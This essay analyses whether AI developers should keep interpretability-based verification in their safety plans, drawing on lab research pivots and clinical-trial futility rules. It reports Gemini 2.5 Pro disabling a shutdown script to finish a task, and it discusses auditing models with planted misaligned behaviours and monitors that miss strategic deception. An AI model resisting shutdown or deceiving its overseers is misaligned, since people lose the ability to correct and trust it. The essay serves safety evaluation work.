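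The team's argument depends on its wanting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) to go well and its own work to pay off within about ten years. The team gives special weight to the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away, because it regards those scenarios as the most important to influence and expects today's models to resemble the dangerous ones more closely if AGI comes soon. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would want to test its work against reality often, because it thinks long-term progress mostly consists of shorter steps. Someone confident that AGI is far off could therefore accept much of the method without the urgency.

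The best-known part of that method is a time limit. When researchers follow their curiosity, the team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. Every few days, they stop to ask what the big idea is. At the end of the two weeks, they look for a task on which their insight makes a measurable difference, ideally while talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one but want to continue, they can set another limit, but the team advises against extending more than once.

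This deals with several of the problems that sunk-cost research describes. The researchers set the limit before they have invested much, and an outsider helps to apply it. They must also justify working on the idea for another two weeks.

Setting a short time limit for each idea can raise or lower the chance of finding a good one. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a good idea has a 30% chance of showing promise in any two-week period. A researcher who spends eight weeks on one idea has a 7.6% chance of finding a promising one, while a researcher who spends two weeks on each of four ideas has an 11.5% chance. But if good ideas never show promise in their first six weeks, the researcher with the two-week limit will find nothing, however many ideas they try, while the one who spends eight weeks on a single idea has a 3% chance.

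Some good ideas do take longer. The team describes a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a language model is. The researchers tried things without a clear goal for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They could then ask, for example, whether strengthening that direction made a model harder to manipulate. The team says the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for such a task from the beginning.

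Even the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, the standard example of pragmatic interpretability, started when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Google DeepMind attributes the group's success to research taste and early access to new frontier models, and doubts that most researchers can count on either. It also accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer time limits.

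The team answers "Maybe?" to readers who ask whether it is just giving up, and concedes that in a strict sense it has given up on complete reverse-engineering. It had already made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It continued its research on probes, steering, hidden goals and new methods, and added black-box methods where they work better.

Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and told it explicitly that shutdown came first. It then always complied, so they stopped without looking at its internals. The researchers had spent years studying model internals but were willing to use a simpler method when it worked, which is some evidence against a strong sunk-cost effect in this team.

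### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since most people "pivot quietly". But he also called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities, and he blamed the approach's long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, one of the field's pioneers.

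The team's own announcement supports part of this charge. In it, the team thanks its colleague Rohin Shah for being right about many of these points well before they were, and credits several other people who had made similar arguments earlier. Another reader had publicly given up on ambitious interpretability almost a year before. So people inside and outside the company had made the case, and the team could have acted on it sooner. The team also says that its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 went much more slowly than it could have.

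A project can be likely to fail and still be worth trying. If ambitious interpretability had a 20% chance of success in 2021, a prediction of failure would probably have been right, but a field with a decade ahead of it might still have been wise to put some people on it. Hendrycks's criticism is more convincing about how many people worked on it and for how long. One reader replied to the charge of hero worship that impact in many fields is heavy-tailed, meaning a few contributions matter far more than the rest. If so, following an exceptional researcher can be a reasonable bet, but the followers still need a way to notice when it is no longer reasonable.

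### Does planning drive out breakthroughs?

Richard Ngo made nearly the opposite complaint. Ngo thinks that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and benefits within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Ngo argues that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out their theories.

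Google DeepMind's team had anticipated this objection and said that it might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field should do, but they agree that some people should do it. In their view, identifying the great ideas is the hard part, and perseverance matters less. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't help identify such ideas, because we remember few of the people who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. Newton and Darwin also had no deadline. A discovery that becomes useful only after decades may be wonderful science without helping a developer that needs verification by 2031.

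Replying to Ngo, Shah said that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Nanda agreed. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thinks incremental approaches can greatly reduce risk. He wrote that a great paradigm shift might achieve more, or might waste a lot of time.

Ngo then made the complaint more precise by distinguishing scientific from engineering approaches to alignment. Ngo said a sign of a scientific approach is that people would know in advance that it works. Shah said that methods such as control and monitoring written reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, but that people wouldn't necessarily know beforehand that the problem was solved.

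For verification, this concession matters more than the argument about Newton. Shah's methods might keep people safe without ever giving them good reason to trust a model in advance, so a developer could fully support the pragmatic approach and still have no prospect of verifying a model with it. Ngo's preferred research at least aims to establish in advance whether a model can be trusted, though nothing in the exchange suggests that it would succeed within a few years.

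Ngo also predicted that pragmatic interpretability might drift from making models safer to producing evidence to persuade politicians and AI company leaders. A year later, Lindsey listed clear public communication about the causes of misalignment as one thing Anthropic needs from interpretability. But Lindsey also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, so Ngo's prediction has only partly come true.

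### Gao's case for carrying on

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which presents Gao's personal view rather than OpenAI's. Gao argues that full understanding would be valuable and that the field is getting closer to it.

In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model carries out one simple behaviour. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads (parts of a network that move information between words) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all, and did not try to cover the network's other main components. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand the result within a day.

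The team also uses a somewhat stricter test. To check that nothing important is missing from the circuit, the researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with its average value and see whether the behaviour survives. They average over all kinds of text the model learned from, whereas earlier work averaged only over examples of the task.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison has a serious limitation. The 2022 researchers studied an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones to have few connections, which makes them easier to interpret. Neurons picked at random from these models are still much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated. Gao also says the method itself can't scale to frontier models. The hope is to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and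 continue from there. Gao guesses that researchers could also extend the technique to existing models, perhaps by explaining a small slice of one at a time.

According to Gao, the strictest tests are so hard that a result which passes a slightly stricter test may look no more impressive than an older result that passed an easier one. Researchers therefore have little incentive to publish it. An outside reviewer who counts striking papers could see a standstill while the work was becoming much more rigorous, and quit too early. The incentive to publish striking results can also hide a real standstill, if researchers keep producing them on easy tests.

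Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but says research is about "big bets with big payoffs". This is sensible advice for a field. A reader who supports Gao said that a promising agenda should mean one that could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, and perhaps a lot of work by AI. Work that takes ten years has an 18% chance of being ready in time if the median timeline is four years, and a 3% chance if it is two. AI could shorten the ten years, but the payoff would have to be enormous to justify a plan that depends on it.

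Gao doesn't ask any company to make its safety plan depend on ambitious interpretability. Even the reader who thought perfect understanding was unattainable wanted most of these projects to continue, because they are likely to give researchers new abilities and to remain useful if AI systems change a lot. People therefore disagree less about whether to fund this work than the posts' titles suggest. A funder could spend a tenth of its budget on Gao's approach indefinitely without relying on it to succeed.

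### Anthropic moves to work that matters within 18 months

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the leading example of a long-term effort to understand networks fully. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey says the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

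The reasons Lindsey gives differ in emphasis from Google DeepMind's. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey writes mostly about new demand for explanations of real incidents and for ways to monitor models whose written reasoning reveals less. A team could have good reasons to meet these needs even if it still thought full understanding was achievable.

If a team stops because its experiments failed, outsiders have evidence that the approach doesn't work, but if it stops to do something more urgent, they mainly learn that it values the other work more. Anthropic shifted partly for each reason, so its shift should lower a funder's estimate of ambitious interpretability less than a clear negative result would.

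The shorter horizon fits a short timeline well. If the median timeline is four years, work that takes six months has a 92% chance of being ready in time, and work that takes 18 months has a 77% chance. If the median is two years, the chances are 84% and 59%. The choice of a shorter horizon is also hard to explain by sunk costs. Anthropic had invested more in full understanding than almost anyone and had about a year left to meet Amodei's public goal. A company trying to justify its past investment would more likely have increased its efforts.

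Anthropic dropped full understanding of models as its interpretability team's primary focus, but kept the team and some basic science. Lindsey describes new research on how models think and generalise, at levels other than individual mechanisms. Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic has changed what it wants from interpretability, but neither change was a switch to the alternatives.

The two decisions together may still have a larger effect than either team intended. Google DeepMind's advice was about the next researcher to join the field, at a time when it believed most people favoured curiosity-driven science. It also said it found it hard to tell whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse-engineering. Fewer people are doing that work after Anthropic's shift, so the same argument is weaker for the next person who considers leaving. If every team decides as if it were the only one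 leaving, the field could abandon an approach that each of them thinks someone should pursue.

This is a problem for companies whose safety plans still assume that verification will become available. Researchers at two of the main companies have switched to goals they can reach with partial understanding, and Gao's approach begins with models far smaller than the ones that need checking. A developer could therefore keep verification in its plan, out of habit or because nobody wants to announce its removal, for years after most of the people who might have built it have moved to other work.

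## What rate of progress should trigger a switch

If a developer decides in advance how fast interpretability has to improve, and what it will do if the results fall short, it is less likely to keep verification in its plan out of habit. The required speed depends on what the developer measures, what level that measure has to reach, and how much time is left. Telling from a few dozen test cases whether research is keeping up is harder than working out the required speed, and so is finding a judge who doesn't gain from the answer.

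### The slowest acceptable rate

The best measure of progress is probably how often the full pre-release audit of the newest model misses planted flaws that the auditors haven't seen before. The developer should run the audit with and without interpretability tools to see what the tools add. Only work that auditors can finish before release should count. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of safety targets that the company has met or changed, warned that using interpretability on a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before its first release.

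For example, if the current miss rate is 40% and the required rate is 1%, the miss rate must halve about 5.3 times (log₂(40)). Starting at 40% is fairly generous to interpretability, because the best tool in the AuditBench study, which was black-box, missed 42% of planted behaviours. Halvings are a convenient unit because each one also roughly halves the chance that a model that passes the check is misaligned.

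With a constant hazard and a median date of need m years away, a developer that accepts a 59% chance of being in time (the figure for a three-year method with a four-year median) has 0.75m years. That is 1.5, 3 or 10.5 years for medians of 2, 4 and 14. In general, if s is the current miss rate, r the required one and p the chance of being in time, the miss rate has to halve at least once every

m × log₂(1/p) / log₂(s/r) years.

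| Required miss rate | Halvings from 40% | Median of 2 years | Median of 4 years | Median of 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 9 months | 18 months | 63 months |
| 1% | 5.3 | 3.4 months | 6.8 months | 24 months |
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 2.1 months | 4.2 months | 15 months |

With a four-year median, the miss rate has to halve about every seven months for three years. If the developer also needs six months at the end to collect some 300 misaligned models and prove the result, the rate has to halve every 5.6 months, or every 2.3 months with a two-year median.

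The choice of model matters as much as the choice of deadline. In the earlier example of a year's research, the fall from 60% to 40% on an old model is a halving every 20 months, just fast enough for a 14-year median. The fall from 60% to 55% on the newest model is a halving every eight years, which is too slow for any of the three medians.

Halvings can also be misleading when a check misses almost everything. When natural language autoencoders helped an AI auditor in May 2026, its miss rate fell from about 97% to about 86%, which is a sixth of a halving. That is less than 3% of the way from 97% to 1% in halvings, but about a fifth of the way in log odds (the logarithm of misses divided by catches). Nobody knows which scale predicts future progress better, because it isn't clear whether the first few catches are the hardest. The two scales roughly agree below a 40% miss rate, so a developer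 could use log odds until its check catches more than half of the planted flaws, and halvings after that.

### What a review can detect

Every measured miss rate contains some luck. If a check misses 20 of 50 test models at one review and 10 of 50 at the next, the miss rate has apparently fallen from 40% to 20%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in that difference, is

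√(0.4 × 0.6/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.089,

or about 9 percentage points. The fall is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. Without any real progress, a fall that large would turn up about once in 80 reviews, so the developer can be fairly confident that something has improved.

Later halvings are much harder to see, because the differences get smaller faster than the noise does.

| Fall in the miss rate | Size in standard errors, with 50 cases per review | Cases per review for 2.2 standard errors |
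|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 2.2 | 50 |
| 20% to 10% | 1.4 | 125 |
| 10% to 5% | 1.0 | 275 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 0.7 | 575 |
| 2.5% to 1.25% | 0.5 | 1,175 |

These figures assume the cases are independent. The 56 models in AuditBench had only 14 hidden behaviours between them. If a tool tends to catch either all the models with a given behaviour or none of them, the test is more like one with 14 cases, and the fall from 40% to 20% is only about 1.2 standard errors.

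Frequent reviews don't solve this. With a four-year median, research that is exactly on schedule reduces the miss rate from 40% to about 29% in three months. With 50 cases at each review, that drop is 1.1 standard errors, so about one time in eight, research on schedule will seem to have made no progress, and equally often, stalled research will seem to be on schedule. Slow progress is even harder to distinguish from none. If the miss rate halves every 24 months, it falls to about 34% after six months, and a developer would need about 560 cases at each review to detect that drop as reliably as they could detect a full halving with 50.

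It makes more sense to hold the first review when research on schedule would have produced one halving, and to add cases after that. With a two-year median timeline, the first review comes after 3.4 months. A developer with a 14-year median has to wait two years for equally good evidence, but has enough time to do so.

Testing the same flaws each time would also reduce the noise. Suppose the check catches every flaw it caught before, plus 10 of the 20 it had missed. If the check were no better than before, all ten changes would be improvements only about once in a thousand times. With two separate sets of flaws, a gain of that size would appear by chance about once in 80 times. But researchers may tune their tools to the familiar flaws. OpenAI also warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise. A developer could keep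 most of the flaws in the test, replace some at each review, and report results for the old and new flaws separately. If the tools improve only on the old flaws, they have probably been tuned to them.

### How clinical trials act on early results

Medical researchers have formal methods for deciding when to stop a trial for futility, which means ending it early because it is unlikely to show that the treatment works. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers set criteria before the trial starts and an outside board reviews the interim results. One common criterion is conditional power, the chance that the finished trial will show a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far. If it falls below a threshold, typically 10% to 20%, the board considers recommending that the trial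 stop.

Most trials could in principle have used such a rule, since most don't succeed. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* counted 8 successes in 33 trials, or 24%.

Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula

conditional power = Φ((b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)).

Here t is the share of the planned data already collected, and b is the interim test score multiplied by √t. θ is the final score the researchers expect, given the effect they assume, and 1.96 is the score they need. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The formula adds the progress so far to the progress still expected, compares the total with the target, and allows for chance variation in the data still to come.

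The answer depends heavily on whether researchers assume that the rest of the trial will show the effect they hoped for at the start or the one they have seen so far. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend using the original effect for the main calculation because the current trend is too unstable. In a trial with a 10% chance of missing a real benefit, that chance rises to 30.6% if the board checks six times and stops whenever conditional power under the current trend drops below 20%. If the board uses the original effect instead, the chance stays at or below 12.5%, even with continuous monitoring.

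LUME-Lung 2, a trial of nintedanib for lung cancer, shows how this can go wrong. In March 2011, with about half of the planned data in, conditional power was 10.3% under the current trend, though it would have been 62% under the original assumption. The board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients, but the final analysis in 2012 showed a statistically significant benefit. A later analysis used the trial doctors' assessments to calculate conditional power at seven points in the trial, and found that it was below 20% only at the point when the board happened to look.

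#### The same calculation for interpretability

A developer can use nearly the same formula. With a four-year median, it needs 5.3 halvings in three years. If it has achieved x halvings after one year, the chance that it reaches the target on time is

Φ((x + 2μ − 5.3) / (σ√2)),

where μ is the expected number of halvings in each remaining year, and σ is how much one year's progress typically varies. Let σ be one halving, and suppose that the first year brought the miss rate down from 40% to 20%, so x = 1.

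The developer's chance of reaching 1% by the end of the third year is 29% if it assumes that research will now proceed at the required 1.8 halvings a year, and 5% if it assumes that the first year's pace will continue. The usual threshold of 20% lies between the two, so whether the developer should switch depends on which assumption it makes.

In medicine, there are good reasons to prefer the original assumption, which often rests on promising results from a smaller trial. But the 1.8 halvings a year assumed here comes from a deadline, and nobody has observed such a rate. A third option, called predictive power, is to start with a range of possible rates, update it with the evidence, and average the chance of success over the updated range. Suppose the developer initially expected 1.2 halvings a year, give or take one. That gives verification a 31% chance of success at the start, close to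 the 30% in the earlier examples. After one year, the chance is as follows.

| Miss rate on the newest model after one year | Chance of reaching 1% within two more years |
|---|---|
| 40% (no progress) | 2% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 5% | 83% |

These chances are calculated as if the measured miss rate were exact, so they are somewhat too extreme for a review with 50 cases. They also leave out the possibility that dangerous systems arrive first.

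#### Where the comparison breaks down

A clinical trial tests one fixed drug on a planned number of patients, so the board monitoring it knows how much evidence is still to come. Nobody knows how much interpretability work remains, and researchers change their methods as they go, so one year's work may have little in common with the previous year's.

Trials also measure what happens to real patients, while auditing games use planted flaws. Even in LUME-Lung 2, the interim review relied on the trial doctors' judgement of whether the cancer had progressed, and the final analysis on that of central reviewers. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues list this difference among the possible reasons for the reversal. Planted flaws probably differ from real ones much more than the doctors' judgements differed from the reviewers'.

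The distinction between two kinds of futility does carry over. The organisers of ACTIV-4B, a trial of treatments to prevent blood clots in people with COVID-19, stopped it because only five of 558 patients had experienced any of the outcomes the treatments were meant to prevent. The trial could no longer answer its question, whether or not the treatments worked. In contrast, a large trial of the HIV vaccine AIDSVAX showed that the vaccine had little or no effect. An interpretability programme with 50 test models is like ACTIV-4B, because it has too few cases to establish a 1% miss rate. If it can't obtain several hundred varied cases by the date of need, the developer won't know that its check is good enough, even if it is. That is a reason to drop verification from the plan, but it isn't evidence that the tools don't work.

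### Three decisions with different burdens of proof

"Switching" covers three decisions that a developer can make separately: starting work on alternatives, ending its safety plan's reliance on verification, and cutting funding for interpretability. If the developer requires the same evidence for all three, it will either start the alternatives too late or cut the research too early.

Work on alternatives should start by the latest safe date worked out earlier, even if there has been no bad news about interpretability. The burden of proof should be on anyone who wants to wait, because starting too early is easier to undo than starting too late.

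**Ending reliance** depends on how verification compares with the alternatives, so there is no special reason to use the customary 20% threshold. In the earlier example, where the alternative works half the time, interpretability was the better choice only if its chance of working was above 56%. By the averaged calculation, the miss rate on the newest model has to fall to about 9% in the first year to raise that chance to 56%. This is lower than the 12% that research exactly on schedule would reach, because a developer that started out sceptical needs more than one year of on-schedule progress to be convinced.

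Since the chance at the outset is only 31%, the developer is below 56% before the year begins. It should therefore take verification out of the plan now, without waiting for a disappointing result. It should keep the research going alongside the alternatives and put verification back if a review gives a good enough result. With 50 test models, a miss rate of 9% means at most four misses. A check that misses 20% of flaws would do that well only about 2% of the time, so such a result would be impressive. It would still fall far short of proving a 1% miss rate, and the developer would need the full set of cases before it trusted a model on this basis.

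**Cutting funding** should need the strongest evidence because it is hard to reverse. A chance of success below 10% would be a reasonable first condition, which in the example means a miss rate still above about 23% after a year. One review with 50 cases is too noisy for this decision, so the developer should wait for a second, larger review. The developer should also check whether interpretability tools improve monitoring, investigations or audits compared with black-box methods alone. If they do, they may deserve funding even with no prospect of verification.

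| Decision | Trigger | Who has to make the case | Example, with a four-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start alternatives | The latest safe start arrives | Whoever wants to wait | Within weeks, for a two-year project |
| End reliance on verification | Verification has a worse chance than the best alternative | Whoever wants to keep relying on it | Now, until the miss rate is on track (about 9% after one year) |
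| Cut interpretability funding | Two poor reviews, and no gain over black-box methods in other uses | Whoever wants to cut | Not before two adequate reviews |

A developer can also cut funding for one method and keep the rest. A Google DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after testing them on practical tasks, and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence without those tests. The team thinks ambitious reverse-engineering should also be judged on practical tasks, not by reconstruction error. This standard may be too strict for the early stages of a long project, but it seems right for a method that a company's safety plan depends on.

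### If progress comes in jumps

Defenders of interpretability can object that a required rate of progress makes little sense for a field that advances through occasional breakthroughs. A team might produce no results for two years and then solve most of the problem in a month.

The calculation can allow for a possible breakthrough by treating progress as less predictable. If one year's progress typically varies by two halvings instead of one, the chance of success after a single halving in the first year rises from 14% to about 27%. That is well above 10%, which is a good reason to keep funding the research, but it is still below 56%, so the developer shouldn't rely on verification.

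Cammarata's findings on readable neurons, published in October 2026, are a useful test of these triggers. A developer that applied them at the end of 2025 would probably have stopped relying on verification, but it wouldn't have had the evidence to cut funding, so the work could have continued. The findings don't include a miss rate, so the developer should plant some flaws in its newest model, give an auditor Cammarata's methods, and measure how many more flaws the auditor catches using those methods. If the result is good enough, verification can return to the plan within months.

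Once a developer stops relying on verification, the researchers working on it may become discouraged, or managers may move them to other projects. Setting the conditions for verification's return in advance would help, since the team would then know what result it needs. Those conditions have to get stricter with time. A miss rate of 9% would be encouraging after one year, but after two and a half years the team would have only six months to halve it more than three times.

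### What happened to the published milestones

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a goal with an earlier deadline than Amodei's 2027 target. By 1 October 2026, it aimed to use interpretability in its alignment assessments to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had moderate confidence that it could achieve the interpretability parts of the goal and high confidence in the rest.

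On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models) included evidence from it. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. The goal also included checking training data against the company's published principles for Claude. Anthropic had stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching.

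It is hard to say whether Anthropic met the interpretability part of the goal. On a modest reading it probably did, since the Sonnet 4.5 audit had already revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed. But Anthropic didn't define how much extra signal would count as meaningful, and evidence can appear in every system card without adding much, so no result could have clearly shown that the company had failed. Anthropic listed the goal as retired, not completed.

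Another goal on the same page had a much clearer test. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It compared the system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of safeguards against biological weapons. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. An interpretability goal could be similar, such as requiring an auditor with interpretability tools to catch at least 10 more of 50 planted flaws than the same auditor catches without them.

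In its current list of goals, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic promises to try not to make goals less ambitious just because it can't achieve them. It says it retired the alignment goal to reflect on which goals are most effective, but outsiders can't check this reason. Since then, the roadmap's alignment section has had no dated goal, although a broader goal to monitor all internal AI development is due on 1 January 2027. Anthropic also considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the gap in its alignment goals may cover an important period.

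Anthropic at least publishes its old goals and explains the changes, so outsiders can criticise them. OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment includes no target level or date for any of its methods. It does describe tracking how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour during training and using this to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run, which is similar to an interim review. A company that can pause an expensive training run because of interim results could presumably review a research programme in the same way.

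#### Keeping criteria honest

Numerical criteria can still be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Someone outside the research team should therefore choose the planted flaws and keep some of them secret from the team.

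A team can also pass by trying repeatedly. A check that misses 20% of flaws has about a 2% chance of missing four or fewer out of 50. If the team runs six separate tests and reports the best, its chance of passing rises to about 11%. Ciolino and colleagues describe the same problem in trials that are checked early for signs of success. In their simulation of a treatment with no effect, the interim results looked significant when only a fifth of the data was in. Researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. One common method with five looks requires a p-value of about 0.016 each time, instead of the usual 0.05. A developer could do the same, or count every test the team runs.

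Strict criteria may be a mistake too, because nobody can foresee everything that will matter. Futility rules in trials are usually non-binding. SHINE, a trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke, had four planned interim reviews, and its board could overrule the thresholds. The trial was stopped after the fourth review, with 1,151 of 1,400 patients enrolled. 20.5% of patients had a good outcome with intensive control, compared with 21.6% with standard care. A developer could likewise allow exceptions, but require a written reason and apply any looser criterion only from the following review. This would let managers respond to something new without letting them rescue a result they had just seen.

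### Who should judge

A judge from outside the company also needs a clear test to apply. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, people bet on whether researchers will find a pattern inside a language model that AI and cognitive science didn't know about in 2006. Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies' safety plans, will decide the answer by personal judgement. Traders have put the chance of a yes at 26%. The question has a date and a named judge, but no test that would reliably give the same answer whoever applied it. A yes would also be little evidence of whether interpretability can find hidden aims.

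Clinical trials come closer to what a developer needs. Their board members have no part in designing or running the study, and calculating conditional power requires access to each group's results. For interpretability, a similar board would hold the list of planted flaws, see the results before the company's managers do, and publish its recommendation.

Existing arrangements don't go that far. According to thezvi, the four outside assessors OpenAI let in during November 2026 are on short pilot projects, and none checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The most relevant project is by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. Its team of six will spend four months assessing, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports,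 but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired still argue that the overall structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

Goodfire, another of the four, would have a conflict of interest in judging whether interpretability works, because it sells interpretability tools. The Information also reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Its expertise would help in designing the tests, but someone else should decide what the results mean for the safety plan.

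Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators from the government or from private organisations it licenses. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that he cites bank supervision as a model. Pankit Desai, head of the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objects that Amodei's plan to slow AI development depends on capability measures that are still being developed, so nobody can enforce limits based on them yet. The miss rate has the same problem, because without a large and varied set of misaligned test models, even a fully independent board would have little evidence to judge.

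Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on who should pay for embedded evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. To apply the triggers, a board needs to know the planted flaws, which of them the auditors found with and without interpretability tools, and how many tests they ran. Access may be easier to arrange for this purpose than for most others, because companies could share all of this without revealing model weights or source code.
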